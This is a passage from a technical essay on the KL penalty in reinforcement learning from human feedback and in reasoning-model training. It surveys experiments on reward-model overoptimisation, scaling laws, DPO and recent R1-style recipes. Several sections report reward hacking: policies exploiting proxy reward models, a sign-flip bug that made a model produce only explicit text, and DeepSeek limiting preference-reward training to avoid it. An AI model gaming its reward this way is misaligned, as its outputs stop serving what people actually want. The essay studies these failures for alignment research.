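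Copying also had an advantage in accuracy. The researchers checked 30 news summaries from each model and found that 29 of the copying model's contained only claims supported by the article, compared with 6 of the pretrained model's.

A programming mistake showed the penalty's effect even more clearly. While reorganising their code, the researchers reversed the sign of the reward. This alone would have produced incoherent text, but the same bug also reversed the sign of the penalty, so training optimised for the lowest human ratings while keeping the model close to natural language. Because labellers had instructions to rate sexually explicit text very low, the model soon wrote nothing else, even when the prompt was innocent. The researchers were asleep at the time and found out when training had finished. The penalty had kept the text fluent but could not correct for the wrong reward.

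### Weakening the penalty step by step

A run with no penalty shows an extreme case. Stiennon and colleagues studied intermediate cases by training a series of summarisation policies with PPO at different values of β, all against an early version of their reward model. Human labellers, rather than a second reward model, judged the results by comparing each policy's summaries with human-written ones.

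With a strong penalty, which allowed only light optimisation, the summaries improved. As the penalty weakened, the labellers' judgments showed overoptimisation. Their preference for the summaries levelled off and then fell, while the reward model kept predicting further gains. Eventually the reward model's predictions were negatively correlated with human preference.

"Learning to Summarize from Human Feedback" includes samples from a policy that had moved 250 nats from the supervised model. For a Reddit post by a 28-year-old man who wanted to learn gymnastics, the policy's summary begins "28yo dude stubbornly postponees start pursuing gymnastics hobby citing logistics reasons". Other summaries follow nearly the same template, with the same misspellings, question marks and pleas for help at the end. Unlike the model that answered every excerpt with the same string, this policy still conveyed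 the rough gist of each post. Its outputs had lost both variety and quality, so someone who saw only the text could have classified the failure as either distribution collapse or overoptimisation.

For a summary at the 48-token limit, 250 nats is more than 5 nats per token, so the policy typically gave each token it chose about 180 times the probability the supervised model gave it. Ziegler and colleagues aimed for only 6 to 10 nats over 24 tokens in their human-labelled style tasks. The samples therefore illustrate the far end of the curve, well beyond where a careful project would stop. Stiennon and colleagues used β = 0.05 for their main runs.

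The InstructGPT researchers at OpenAI tested a range of values for the KL coefficient β, including zero. Labellers rated outputs poorly at both β = 0 and β = 2, and the best results came at around 0.01 to 0.02. A coefficient of 2 is at least 100 times the best values, which leaves the policy little room to improve on the supervised model. The runs also mixed in updates on pretraining text, which helps keep the policy's writing close to that of the original model. The penalty was evidently still needed, since outputs were poor at β = 0 even with this mixing.

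The right penalty strength also depends on the reward model. In *Unpacking DPO and PPO*, researchers at the Allen Institute for AI and the University of Washington trained a 13-billion-parameter policy against two reward models, one of the same size and one with 70 billion parameters. With the smaller reward model, average performance on their 11 benchmarks dropped sharply as β shrank. With the larger one, performance held up better under a weaker penalty and peaked at a lower β. They consider this consistent with earlier findings that larger reward models are harder to overoptimise.

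In their results, the best coefficient depended on the benchmark. On AlpacaEval 2, where GPT-4 judges the model's answers, performance was highest at the weakest penalty. The reward models had been trained on GPT-4's preferences, so optimising harder against them also raised the scores GPT-4 gave. But accuracy on GSM8k, a set of grade-school mathematics problems, fell under the same weak penalty, a loss that AlpacaEval 2 alone would not have shown.

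### Lost abilities

Human ratings and AlpacaEval scores don't show whether a model has lost abilities it had before. The InstructGPT researchers tested whether a stronger penalty could prevent such losses. They trained a 1.3-billion-parameter model without the pretraining updates, and measured drift from the pretrained model instead of the supervised one because they wanted to preserve the pretrained model's abilities. They raised β as high as 2.0, a hundred times their default.

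Performance on the reading tests DROP and SQuAD still didn't fully recover, and the reward dropped considerably. Mixing in pretraining text restored performance with little loss of reward, once those updates had enough weight. This is probably because the penalty applies only to the policy's responses to the training prompts, so it doesn't directly limit how the model behaves on other kinds of text, while pretraining data covers a far wider range.

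*Unpacking DPO and PPO* reads the same sweep slightly more favourably, citing it as evidence that tuning β can partly control these losses. The two accounts are compatible. A stronger penalty can reduce forgetting, as the fall in GSM8k accuracy at low β also suggests, but the penalty was poorly suited to eliminating it.

### Stopping earlier or improving the reward model

With the same number of training steps, a run with a lower β will usually end up further from the reference policy. Comparing the two runs therefore doesn't show whether the penalised one did better because of the penalty or because it moved less far. Separating these explanations requires stopping the unpenalised run when it reaches the same divergence. Later experiments with a known true reward made this comparison, and the explicit penalty gave little advantage. Jaques and colleagues compared only their final chatbots,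 and the gibberish that Ziegler and colleagues published came from a model that had already reached an extreme score. An earlier checkpoint from either study might have been quite usable.

The length of training matters even when the penalty stays on. *Unpacking DPO and PPO* extended its best run from one pass through the prompts to three. Scores on AlpacaEval 2 kept improving, but GSM8k scores peaked after one pass, and scores on IFEval, a test of following precise instructions, peaked after half a pass. In the paper's pilot experiments, training beyond one pass sometimes collapsed entirely despite the penalty. The InstructGPT researchers saw a milder decline when they doubled the length of training for a 1.3-billion-parameter model. Its scores on DROP and SQuAD started above GPT-3's and ended slightly below, even though the training included pretraining text.

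The other possible explanation is a better reward model. Stiennon and colleagues optimised summaries with best-of-N, which draws N summaries from the supervised model and keeps the one with the highest score, without any policy training. Quality peaked later and much higher when the score came from their learned reward models than when it came from ROUGE, a standard measure of word overlap with a human-written summary. The supervised model and selection method were the same, so the difference came from the score. Ziegler and colleagues found something similar with the penalty in place, where labellers preferred a policy trained on human comparisons to one trained on the Amazon review classifier in 77% of contexts.

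The results on reward-model size in *Unpacking DPO and PPO* are consistent with this, but the gain was small. The 70-billion-parameter reward model raised the benchmark average from 62.2 to 62.8, mostly through better mathematics scores. The supervised model had scored 56.8. The run with the larger reward model also used a lower β, so the comparison can't separate the two effects.

Researchers can also repair the reward model during training by collecting new labels on the policy's current outputs. Ziegler and colleagues compared this online approach with offline training for summarisation, using the same number of labels for both. The 71% preference for the online policy's Reddit summaries, quoted earlier, comes from their paper's introduction, but the results table gives 64% for Reddit and 65% for news articles.

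Even the lower figures are somewhat uncertain, because each comparison rests on a single training run per condition and runs varied a great deal. In the same table, the Reddit policy trained on 60,000 labels beat the one trained on 30,000 only 40% of the time, which is hard to explain except by noise or poor labels. The online and offline runs both included the KL penalty, and the researchers report no online run without it. Such a run would have shown whether fresh labels can replace the penalty or only add to its effect.

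## Experiments with a known true reward

Researchers need the true reward at every stage of a training run to separate the effect of the penalty from the effect of stopping earlier. Human labellers are too slow and expensive to supply it, so Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, instead treated the scores of one fixed "gold" reward model as the true reward. They could then calculate the true reward of any response with little compute.

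### A reward model in place of people

The gold model was InstructGPT's reward model, with 6 billion parameters. Gao and colleagues took pairs of responses from a supervised policy and always labelled the one with the higher gold score as preferred. Like human labels, these labels recorded only the choice, not the scores behind it. The team kept 10% of the 100,000 comparisons for validation and trained proxy reward models with 3 million to 3 billion parameters on the rest. They then optimised a policy, usually with 1.2 billion parameters, against a proxy and recorded its proxy and gold scores throughout.

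They optimised either with PPO, setting the KL penalty to zero in every experiment but one, or with best-of-n selection, using the proxy's scores to choose among the supervised policy's responses.

One sample prompt in the paper is the riddle "What is full of holes but still holds water?" The best of 10 responses was "A sponge", with a proxy score of 0.23 and a gold score of 0.48. The best of 100 was a description of a tornado, with a proxy score of 0.90 and a gold score of −0.34. The best of 30,000 was a definition of a pothole, and the gold score rose to 0.55. Scores on single prompts are this erratic, and the paper's curves are smooth because they average over many prompts.

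The design can miss errors that the gold model and the proxies share. All of them are GPT-3 models with a score output added, so they may overrate the same text, and the experiment would then count that text as good. Gao and colleagues list this correlation among their reasons for caution. They also point out that the setup leaves out any gap between what labellers choose and what people want.

### How far best-of-n moves the policy

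Best-of-n changes no weights, but it does change the distribution of responses, and that distribution has a KL divergence from the original. Suppose no two responses have the same score. Let u be the fraction of the reference policy's responses that score below a given response. For that response to win, the other n − 1 draws must all score lower, so best-of-n multiplies its probability by n u^(n−1). The log-ratio is log n + (n − 1) log u. Among winning responses log u averages −1/n, which gives

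KL = log n − (n − 1)/n.

For n = 1,000 this is 6.908 − 0.999 = 5.91 nats. The largest experiment used n = 60,000 and reached 10.0 nats, so sixty times as many samples added only about 4 nats.

When responses can repeat, the formula is only an upper bound, as *Information Theoretic Guarantees For Policy Alignment In Large Language Models* (2024) notes. If the reference policy has just ten equally likely responses, no selection rule can produce a KL divergence from it above log 10 ≈ 2.3 nats, however large n becomes. *Theoretical guarantees on the best-of-n alignment policy* (2024) computes the exact divergence for small response sets and shows that it levels off while the formula's value keeps rising. The formula should be close to the exact divergence for long free-form text, but it can overstate the divergence for short answers.

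PPO runs reach much higher KL divergences than best-of-n, which would need more than 10^43 samples to match a PPO run at 100 nats. PPO also needs more divergence than best-of-n to raise or lower gold reward by the same amount. Gao and colleagues conclude that KL divergence is a poor way to compare the amount of optimisation across methods, because a policy can drift in ways that affect neither the proxy nor the gold reward, and a small, targeted change can have a large effect.

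### Two curves with a peak

In both cases the gold score rose and then fell while the proxy score kept climbing. With d = √KL, these formulas fitted the gold score:

best-of-n: R(d) = d (α_bon − β_bon d)

reinforcement learning: R(d) = d (α_RL − β_RL log d)

The β in these formulas is a fitted constant that describes how quickly the gains erode. It is unrelated to the penalty coefficient β.

For best-of-n, the slope is α_bon − 2β_bon d, so the gold score peaks at d = α_bon/(2β_bon), where it is α_bon²/(4β_bon). (By the formula, α_bon/(2β_bon) is the d at which the maximum occurs, though a chart caption in the paper gives it as the maximum score.) The gain is gone at twice that d, which is four times the KL divergence at the peak.

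For reinforcement learning, the slope is α_RL − β_RL log d − β_RL, so the gold score peaks at d = e^(α_RL/β_RL − 1), where it equals β_RL d. The gain falls back to zero when d is e times its value at the peak, which makes the KL divergence about 7.4 times as large. With invented coefficients α_RL = 0.8 and β_RL = 0.3, the score peaks at 1.59 when d = 5.29, or 28 nats, and returns to zero at 207 nats. The researchers acknowledge that the formula can't be right for very small d, because its slope goes to infinity as d approaches zero.

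Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula using data up to n = 1,000, and it predicted the results of a later experiment with 60,000 samples well. The coefficients changed smoothly with the size of the proxy. In the reinforcement-learning runs, one value of α_RL worked for every proxy, while β_RL fell as proxies grew, which moves the peak to a larger divergence and a higher true reward. Policy size made less difference than proxy size. A policy with 6 billion parameters started from a better score and gained less than one with 1.2 billion, but both peaked at almost the same divergence.

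Random error in the proxy can't explain the fall. Suppose the proxy score equals the gold score plus independent noise, and both are normally distributed. Then the expected gold gain is the proxy gain multiplied by

variance of gold / (variance of gold + variance of noise).

If the two variances are equal, each one-point gain in proxy score brings, on average, a half-point gain in gold score, so the gold score rises more slowly but never falls. Gao and colleagues attribute the downturn in gold score mainly to responses unlike any in the proxy's training data, where its scores stop tracking quality. For example, if the longer answer was better in every training comparison, a proxy might learn to reward length and keep rewarding it well past the point where extra length helps.

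The reinforcement-learning formula also gives a rough estimate of how much fresh labels help. Suppose training covers the distance d in k equal stages, with a new reward model trained at the start of each, and each stage follows the same curve from its own starting point. The total gain in true reward is then k × (d/k)(α_RL − β_RL log(d/k)), which is β_RL d log k more than a single stage would give. Gao and colleagues didn't test these assumptions, and they expect the calculation to fail when the stages become very short. It does suggest that retraining the reward model helps because each new model starts the policy again on the steep part of the curve.

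### The penalty as early stopping

In the one experiment that used the penalty, Gao and colleagues trained policies with several penalty strengths, using 1.2-billion-parameter models for both policy and proxy. At any given KL divergence, the penalised runs had a higher proxy score than the unpenalised one, but no better gold score. They followed the same curve of gold score against divergence and settled at an earlier point on it, so the effect on the gold score was "akin to early stopping".

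The higher proxy score is expected in theory. A Gibbs policy has the highest proxy reward of any policy at the same divergence, because a policy that beat it would also beat it on the penalised objective, which the Gibbs policy maximises. Training with the penalty pushes the proxy reward toward this maximum. But the extra proxy reward brought no measurable gain in true reward, so the penalty widened the gap between the two in this experiment. The researchers therefore switched the penalty off in all their other experiments.

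*Conditioning Predictive Models* adds that stopping at a chosen KL divergence is an implicit form of KL regularisation. It also notes that the two procedures must produce different policies, since their proxy scores differ, even if their average gold scores match.

This result comes from one experiment, and a different algorithm, or PPO with larger steps, might give a different one. Gao and colleagues warn that they had seen some evidence that the result "could be particularly sensitive to hyperparameters", and they mostly used default PPO settings. Their run without a KL penalty was still constrained, because PPO limits policy changes, which also slows the drift from the initial policy. They say they don't know why this indirect limit seemed to cause less overoptimisation than an explicit penalty.

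Textbooks also don't fully reflect this finding. Lambert writes, without giving a source, that a higher penalty reduces overoptimisation at a given KL distance. Gao and colleagues' measurements contradict this.

### Why removing the penalty still hurts

This result is compatible with the ablations, in which runs without a penalty produced gibberish or outputs that were rated poorly. Ablations usually compare runs after similar amounts of training, whereas Gao and colleagues compared them at the same KL divergence.

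The invented coefficients from above show how both results can be true. Suppose a penalised run settles at 20 nats, where its gold score is 1.57, and an unpenalised run trained for the same number of steps ends at 150 nats with a score of 0.59. A comparison of the two final models would correctly show that dropping the penalty did harm. But the unpenalised run also scored 1.57 when it passed 20 nats, so a checkpoint saved then would have been just as good.

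In ordinary use, the penalty prevents damage mainly by limiting how far training goes. An engineer who drops it has to decide when to stop training another way. Neither the penalty nor early stopping finds the peak in true reward by itself, because the proxy score looks good on both sides of the peak. Someone still has to choose β or the stopping point by checking outputs against a better standard than the proxy.

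However, the equivalence covers only the average gold score. Gao and colleagues didn't compare the variety of the outputs or the abilities the models had kept, so their result provides little evidence about whether early stopping would prevent distribution collapse or forgetting as well as the penalty does.

*Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (Coste, Anwar and colleagues, 2023) describes a replication with open models, using a 7-billion-parameter gold model, a 1.4-billion-parameter policy and proxies of up to 1.3 billion parameters. Some experiments flipped 25% of the labels to imitate disagreement among human judges. With a single reward model and noisy labels, eliminating overoptimisation through the KL penalty alone required a coefficient of 0.2, which reduced performance considerably. The coefficient that gave a single reward model its best final gold score was only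 0.01. A run can therefore decline somewhat from its peak and still finish with a higher gold score than one held back throughout by a strong penalty.

They got better results by using a more conservative reward. They trained five reward models on the same data with different random seeds, and scored each response by either the lowest of the five scores or the average minus a multiple of the variance. If four models score a response at about 1 and the fifth at 3, the average is about 1.4, but the lowest score is about 1. With these rewards, a KL penalty of just 0.01 eliminated overoptimisation with no notable loss of performance. Without a KL penalty, the ensembles reduced overoptimisation but didn't eliminate it.

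This makes sense if distance from the reference policy is only a rough proxy for whether the reward model can score a response reliably. The reward model can be wrong about some responses near the reference policy and still be reliable on others far from it. *Mitigating Reward Over-Optimization in RLHF via Behavior-Supported Regularization* (2025) tests that idea more directly. Its method, BSPO, models the region where the reward model's predictions should be valid and keeps the policy inside it, however far that is from the reference policy. In the paper's experiments, the KL penalty kept the gold reward rising only near the initial policy, while BSPO avoided overoptimisation at larger divergences.

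### The same curve without a reward model

Direct alignment algorithms skip the reward model and train the policy on the comparisons themselves. The best known is direct preference optimization (DPO). It starts from the Gibbs formula solved for the reward. The difference between two rewards doesn't contain Z, so the difference can go straight into the Bradley-Terry loss. For a preferred response y_c and a rejected one y_r, with β as the penalty coefficient again, the loss is

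−log σ( β log [π(y_c)/π_ref(y_c)] − β log [π(y_r)/π_ref(y_r)] ).

Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, found that overoptimisation still occurs with direct alignment algorithms such as DPO, even though there is no separate proxy for the policy to exploit and training generates no new text. They trained models of 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters on about 92,000 comparisons of Reddit summaries, using DPO and two variants with different loss functions (IPO and SLiC), each at seven values of β. GPT-4 then compared the models' summaries with those in the dataset.

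As the KL divergence grew, the win rate rose and then fell. Runs with a wide KL budget often did best after seeing only a quarter of the data, then got worse. The smallest model drifted furthest and began to decline almost at once, while the largest showed little or no decline under IPO.

Gao and colleagues' formula for reinforcement learning fitted these win rates well, with about half the error of a quadratic in the KL divergence. But a quadratic in d, the form of the best-of-n formula, fitted about equally well, so the data confirm that the win rate rises and then falls but don't show which formula is right. The evidence is also weaker than that from a gold-model experiment, because the experiment used GPT-4's verdicts in place of the true reward, and no gold model produced the training labels.

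Rafailov and colleagues attribute the problem to how little the DPO loss constrains the policy. Suppose a prompt has three possible responses, all equally likely under the reference policy, and the dataset has two contradictory labels, one preferring the first response to the second and one the reverse. The loss is lowest whenever the first two responses are equally likely. Policies with probabilities of 0.5, 0.5 and 0 and of 0.01, 0.01 and 0.98 both minimise it, although the second nearly always gives the third response, which has no label. The second policy has drifted 0.99 nats from the reference. The RLHF objective would add a penalty of β × 0.99 for this drift, since it measures drift on the policy's own samples. The DPO loss measures drift only on the responses in the dataset and adds no penalty.

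The same thing happened in a small artificial task, where a recurrent network chose paths through a tree. After training on a single comparison, the network often put substantial probability on paths that weren't in the data, and the probability of the preferred path could fall along with that of the rejected one. So although DPO is derived from the KL-regularised objective, with limited data it doesn't enforce the KL penalty on outputs outside the data, where the penalty is needed most.

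### How large a KL budget the data can support

If the errors come from training the reward model on too little data, more comparisons should allow more optimisation. Gao and colleagues found that proxies trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons barely beat chance. Beyond that, more data gave better gold scores, but the coefficients followed no clear law as the data grew. *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2026) proposes such a law.

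Their model is deliberately simple. Every possible response has a true reward drawn independently from a normal distribution with mean μ and standard deviation σ (a different σ from the function in the Bradley-Terry formula). For any given prompt, each response is a suitable answer with probability p. The learner has M comparisons, over pairs that nobody chose with knowledge of the rewards, and it may move up to K nats on average from a base policy that knows nothing about the rewards. Its expected gain over that base policy is then at most

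σ √(2 min{K, log(1 + 2pM)}).

So there are two ceilings, one set by the KL budget and one by the data, and the lower one applies.

The first follows from a fact about the Gibbs policy, that no policy's penalised reward can exceed (1/η) log Z. Applied to the true reward, measured from its mean, this gives for every positive t

gain ≤ K/t + (1/t) log E[e^(t(R − μ))],

where R is the reward of a response from the base policy, and t plays the role of η. For a normal distribution the last term is tσ²/2. The right-hand side is smallest at t = √(2K)/σ, where both terms equal σ√(K/2), and their sum is σ√(2K). This is the same square root that the Gibbs policy produces when scores are normally distributed. A learner who knew the true rewards exactly could do no better with K nats.

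For the second ceiling, note that M comparisons involve at most 2M responses. The data give no information about any other response, so choosing one earns μ on average. The most the learner can hope for is the best suitable response among those compared, or no gain if none beats the mean. Call that best gain G. Since e^(tG) can't exceed 1 plus the sum of e^(t(R_i − μ)) over the suitable compared responses, and on average there are at most 2pM of those,

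E[e^(tG)] ≤ (1 + 2pM) e^(t²σ²/2).

Jensen's inequality turns this into E[G] ≤ log(1 + 2pM)/t + tσ²/2. This is the earlier expression with K replaced by log(1 + 2pM), so minimising over t as before gives E[G] ≤ σ√(2 log(1 + 2pM)). Neither half of the proof depends on how the learner uses the comparisons or on whether the labels are noisy.

With p = 0.01 and M = 300,000, the data ceiling is 4.17σ. Ten times as many comparisons would raise it by 12%, to 4.69σ. If the KL budget is only 4 nats, the ceiling is 2.83σ and the extra data don't raise it.

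Aouad and colleagues also show how close a learner can get to this bound. Given M comparisons, their learner picks about √(2M) responses and compares every pair. For 300,000 comparisons, that is 774 responses. This gives a complete ranking, and the policy then favours the highest-ranked suitable responses as far as its KL budget K allows. If the labels are noisy, the learner ranks responses by their share of wins. For large budgets and datasets, the gain approaches σ√(2 min{K, log(p√(2M))}). For a fixed p, the upper and lower bounds come within a factor of about √2 of each other as M grows. The gap can be wider at realistic sizes. With p = 0.01, M = 300,000 and an ample KL budget, the upper bound formula gives 4.17σ and the lower gives 2.02σ.

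From this they derive a rule of thumb that the KL budget should grow like log(pM). With a smaller budget, the policy doesn't use all the information in the data. A larger one can't bring more true reward, and they warn that it risks overoptimisation. Under this rule, ten times as many comparisons raise the budget by only 2.3 nats. The rule doesn't give an absolute number, because p is a stylised quantity that nobody can look up. At M = 300,000, log(pM) is 12.6 nats if p = 1 and 8.0 if p = 0.01. PPO would probably need more than either figure, given how much it diverges without gaining reward.

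The theorem explains why gains in true reward must stop, but not why true reward then falls. In the construction that achieves the lower bound, the proxy is the average true reward given the data. A policy's expected proxy reward therefore equals its expected true reward, so optimising the proxy harder never lowers expected true reward. The construction leaves out the systematic errors that real reward models make on unfamiliar text.

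To test the law, the researchers used a 70-billion-parameter gold model, Llama-3.3-Nemotron-70B-Reward, and proxies of 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters built on Qwen3. A 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model wrote 600 responses to each of 1,000 user prompts, and the researchers paired the responses into 300,000 comparisons. They trained proxies on between 600 comparisons and the full set, with 300 comparisons per prompt. They then optimised against each proxy on 128 new prompts, with 8,192 responses per prompt, and recorded the highest average gold score reached with that proxy.

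They fitted this peak score with a + b f(M) for four choices of f. For the smallest proxy with noiseless labels and best-of-n, the share of variance explained (R²) was:

| f(M) | R² |
|---|---|
| √(log M) | 0.992 |
| log M | 0.990 |
| √M | 0.803 |
| M | 0.571 |

For √(log M), R² ranged across proxy sizes from 0.970 to 0.992 with noiseless labels, and from 0.947 to 0.963 with random labels, a third of which differed from the noiseless ones.

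These results rule out growth in proportion to M or √M. They distinguish much less clearly between √(log M) and log M, which are nearly linear functions of each other over this range. The plain logarithm fitted slightly better for the smallest proxy with noisy labels, and the square root fitted statistically significantly better only for the two larger proxies with noiseless labels. On the four prompts that the researchers examined, the gold scores were skewed toward low values rather than normally distributed, so the law seems to hold somewhat beyond its assumptions.

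The researchers used best-of-n and exponential tilting in these experiments rather than training a policy. Exponential tilting reweights the 8,192 sampled responses by e^(ηr) to approximate the Gibbs policy, and it gave nearly the same results as best-of-n. That supports the law for an ideal KL-regularised optimiser, but a PPO run may behave differently. The fits test the rule for setting the KL budget only indirectly, because they concern the height of the peak rather than the divergence at which it occurs.

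## Large reasoning runs that weaken or drop the penalty

The experiments so far mostly used a learned reward model. Developers now also use large-scale reinforcement learning to teach models to reason about mathematics, code and logic puzzles, where a program can check the answer. Some use a much smaller β than was common in RLHF, and others have removed the KL penalty.

### Rewards checked by a rule

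*DeepSeek-R1* (2025) describes the best-known run of this kind. Researchers at the Chinese company DeepSeek trained R1-Zero from a pretrained model without supervised fine-tuning. A response earned an accuracy reward if its final answer matched the known solution or its program passed tests, and a format reward for marking off its reasoning correctly. The researchers avoided learned reward models for these tasks because they had found that models could exploit them during large-scale training. Over 10,400 training steps, R1-Zero's accuracy on AIME 2024, an American school mathematics competition, rose from 15.6% to 77.9%.

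Their algorithm, Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), samples a group of responses to each question, here 16. A response's advantage is its reward minus the group's average, divided by the group's standard deviation, so GRPO doesn't need the extra network that PPO trains to predict rewards. If 4 of the 16 responses are correct and earn 1 while the rest earn 0, the average is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43. Each correct response then has an advantage of 1.73 and each wrong one −0.58. GRPO also puts the KL penalty in the loss as a separate term instead of including it in the reward.

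*Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2025) gives the clearest argument for dropping the penalty. In RLHF, the penalty keeps the policy close to the text on which the reward model is accurate. A rule that compares an answer with the known solution stays accurate as the policy drifts, so this reason no longer applies. Dropping the penalty also saves the memory and computation that the reference model needs. The Gibbs formula supports their argument. If the proxy reward and the true reward are identical, their covariance is a variance, which can't be negative, so weakening the penalty never lowers the optimum's true reward.

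*DAPO* (2025), from ByteDance and Tsinghua University, gives a different reason for dropping the penalty. A model that learns long chains of reasoning can move far from its initial version, so the restriction is "not necessary". This argument is weaker on its own, because policies trained against a bad reward model also move far. It depends on DAPO's accurate reward, which is +1 for a correct answer and −1 for a wrong one.

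Longer responses do make the total penalty for drift larger, though. Suppose a policy writes 10,000 tokens and drifts by 0.01 nats per token, or 100 nats in total. At β = 0.05 the penalty is 5 points of reward, far more than the 1 point a correct answer earns. At β = 0.001 the penalty is 0.1 points.

Vassoyan, Beau and Plaud (2025), in *Ignore the KL Penalty!*, found a small case where the penalty held back a change the model needed. They trained an 85-million-parameter GPT-2 to add numbers of up to seven digits step by step, then used reinforcement learning to teach it to add eight-digit numbers. Success depended on a few "critical tokens" at the steps where the extra digit comes in, because a mistake there always led to a wrong answer. Under the standard penalty, the probability of the right token often fell back to its starting value.

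Their remedy is to penalise drift less where the pretrained model is uncertain. They multiply each token's log-ratio by a power of the pretrained model's certainty, 1 − H/H_max, where H is the entropy of its next-token distribution and H_max is the highest possible entropy. This certainty was about 0.13 lower at critical tokens than elsewhere. If it is close to 1 elsewhere, an exponent of 10 cuts the penalty on critical tokens to about a quarter and hardly changes the rest. The policy trained with this weighted penalty did much better. However, a token that the pretrained model gets wrong with full confidence still carries the full penalty, and Vassoyan and colleagues tested only one small model on one task.

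### Four recipes

NVIDIA's researchers kept a small KL penalty in the recipe often called ProRL. In *Scaling Up RL* (2025), they say they think the case for removing the penalty applies mostly to pretrained models that have had no supervised fine-tuning. Their starting model could already reason coherently, so staying near it had some value. They report that the penalty stabilised training and kept the policy's entropy from collapsing.

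| Recipe | Starting model | Reward | β | Reference policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *DeepSeek-R1* (R1-Zero) | DeepSeek-V3-Base | Rules for accuracy and format | 0.001 | Latest policy, every 400 steps |
| *Scaling Up RL* | DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | Automatic checks in five domains | 0.0001 | Recent policy, when progress stalls or reverses |
| *DAPO* | Qwen2.5-32B | Rule for correct answers | 0 | None |
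| Liu and colleagues | Qwen2.5-Math-7B | Rule for correct answers | 0 | None |

The last column matters as much as the coefficient. If each stage between replacements reached its Gibbs optimum, it would multiply the probabilities by e^(ηr), so after k stages the original probabilities would be multiplied by e^(kηr). R1-Zero's run had 26 stages of 400 steps, so its β of 0.001 would be equivalent to a β of about 0.00004 toward the original model. Real stages probably stop short of their optimum, but a penalty with a moving reference still mainly limits how fast the policy drifts and puts little limit on the total distance.

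NVIDIA's researchers introduced their resets because the KL term increasingly dominated the loss and the policy stopped changing much. *EMA Policy Gradient* (2026) updates the anchor more gradually, using an exponential moving average.

We can't learn much about the penalty itself from successful recipes. *DAPO* raises the AIME score from 30 to 50 by adding five changes to GRPO, but removing the penalty isn't one of the five. Liu and colleagues assumed β = 0 throughout. NVIDIA's second run is a cleaner comparison because it kept the first run's settings. Validation scores improved again after the reset, but the reset also cleared the optimiser's stored state, which could have helped by itself. Later resets came with new data, different rewards or more samples per question.

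The recipes also differ in how tightly they clip updates. *DAPO* lets a token's probability rise by 28% before clipping takes effect, while the first reinforcement-learning stage of DeepSeek's later model, R1, allowed an elevenfold rise. *UloRL* (2025) follows DAPO in dropping the penalty, which adds to the evidence that such runs can work. But teams rarely publish failures, so we don't know how many such runs have failed.

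Smaller experiments that change only the penalty are more informative. *Few-Shot Vision-Language Reasoning for Satellite Imagery via Verifiable Rewards* (2025) compares a β of 0.001 with GRPO's older default of 0.04. The weaker penalty gave slightly better scores on three of four tests. With the stronger penalty, the model wrote long and often nonsensical responses for about 200 steps before it recovered, so a larger coefficient doesn't always make training more stable.

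Shah, Obando-Ceron and colleagues (2025), in *A Comedy of Estimators*, trained models of 7 and 8 billion parameters on mathematics problems and found that accuracy fell as β rose. On a code-reasoning task, a 4-billion-parameter model did best with no penalty. They also trained asynchronously, as many large projects do to save time, so that the policy learned from responses generated by a version several updates older. This training was unstable without a penalty, but a suitably implemented penalty with a β of 0.005 stabilised it. The penalty can therefore help keep optimisation stable even when the reward is accurate.

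### What a correct answer leaves out

R1-Zero's reasoning was hard to read and sometimes mixed English with Chinese. Its reward covered only the answer and the format, and a small KL penalty against a moving reference model didn't keep the text readable. R1's training added a reward for the share of words in the intended language, which slightly reduced performance. Rule-checked rewards are still proxies if people want more than a correct result. Bad reasoning can end in the right number, and a program can pass every test but fail on other inputs.

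The loss function can also cause problems. Liu and colleagues point out that GRPO divides each response's loss by its length, so each token in a wrong answer of 10,000 tokens is discouraged only a tenth as strongly as each token in a wrong answer of 1,000. This encourages the policy to make its wrong answers long. GRPO also divides by the group's standard deviation, which gives extra weight to questions that the policy nearly always gets right or nearly always gets wrong. Their corrected version, Dr. GRPO, removes both divisions. In NVIDIA's third run, the model began repeating answers without stopping while the KL penalty was on. The researchers dealt with this by penalising responses that didn't end properly.

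Distribution collapse can happen without reward errors, so an accurate rule-based reward doesn't prevent it. The DAPO researchers saw entropy fall quickly in their first runs with PPO and GRPO, until some groups contained nearly identical responses. This also stops learning, because when all the responses in a group earn the same reward, their advantages are zero. The researchers traced part of the problem to clipping. With the usual limit of 0.2, a token with a probability of 1% can rise only to 1.2% in one batch, while a token at 90% can rise to nearly 100%. Raising the upper limit to 0.28 kept entropy higher without any KL penalty. NVIDIA raised it to 0.4 and still found the penalty a stronger and more stable remedy. *The Choice of Divergence* (2025) proposes keeping a penalty but changing its form, for example to the Jensen-Shannon divergence, which averages how far each policy is from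 their midpoint.

Overoptimisation became a problem again when DeepSeek went back to using learned reward models. R1's final stage of reinforcement learning combined rule-checked rewards with reward models for helpfulness and safety. DeepSeek used these preference rewards only in the last 400 of 1,700 steps, in effect a form of early stopping, because it found that training on them for longer could lead to reward hacking.

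### Drift without a penalty

A policy may also stay fairly close to its starting point without a penalty. In *RL's Razor*, Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025) trained a 3-billion-parameter language model on mathematics, science questions and tool use, and a robot-control model on picking up a can. They compared GRPO, with a pass-or-fail reward and no KL penalty, to supervised fine-tuning across dozens of settings. When the two methods performed similarly on the new task, the GRPO models' scores on unrelated benchmarks barely fell, while the supervised models' scores fell much more. The GRPO models also had a smaller KL divergence from the original model.

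Shenfeld and colleagues explain this by noting that reinforcement learning samples from the current policy and reweights what it already produces, whereas supervised fine-tuning pulls the policy toward text from elsewhere. Lai and colleagues had instead credited learning from wrong answers. When Shenfeld and colleagues tested this, they found that the source of the answers made the difference. A model trained only on its own correct answers behaved like GRPO, while an offline method that used both correct and wrong answers behaved like supervised fine-tuning.

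They also prove that, with a pass-or-fail reward and under some regularity conditions, policy gradient converges to the fully correct policy closest in KL divergence to the starting policy. If the model can represent every distribution, that policy is Dymetman's filtered model. But the theorem requires that any mixture of two allowed policies is also allowed, which needn't hold for neural networks. Dymetman's small model, for example, missed a correct solution that was closer to the starting policy.

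The R² of 0.96 between KL divergence and forgetting, which Lambert quotes, comes from a toy experiment. A three-layer network learned to tell even from odd handwritten digits, and any even digit counted as a correct label for an even image. Many correct solutions were therefore possible, at different distances from the original network. When the researchers picked the labels closest to the original network, supervised training caused even less forgetting than reinforcement learning. In their language-model experiments, R² was 0.71.

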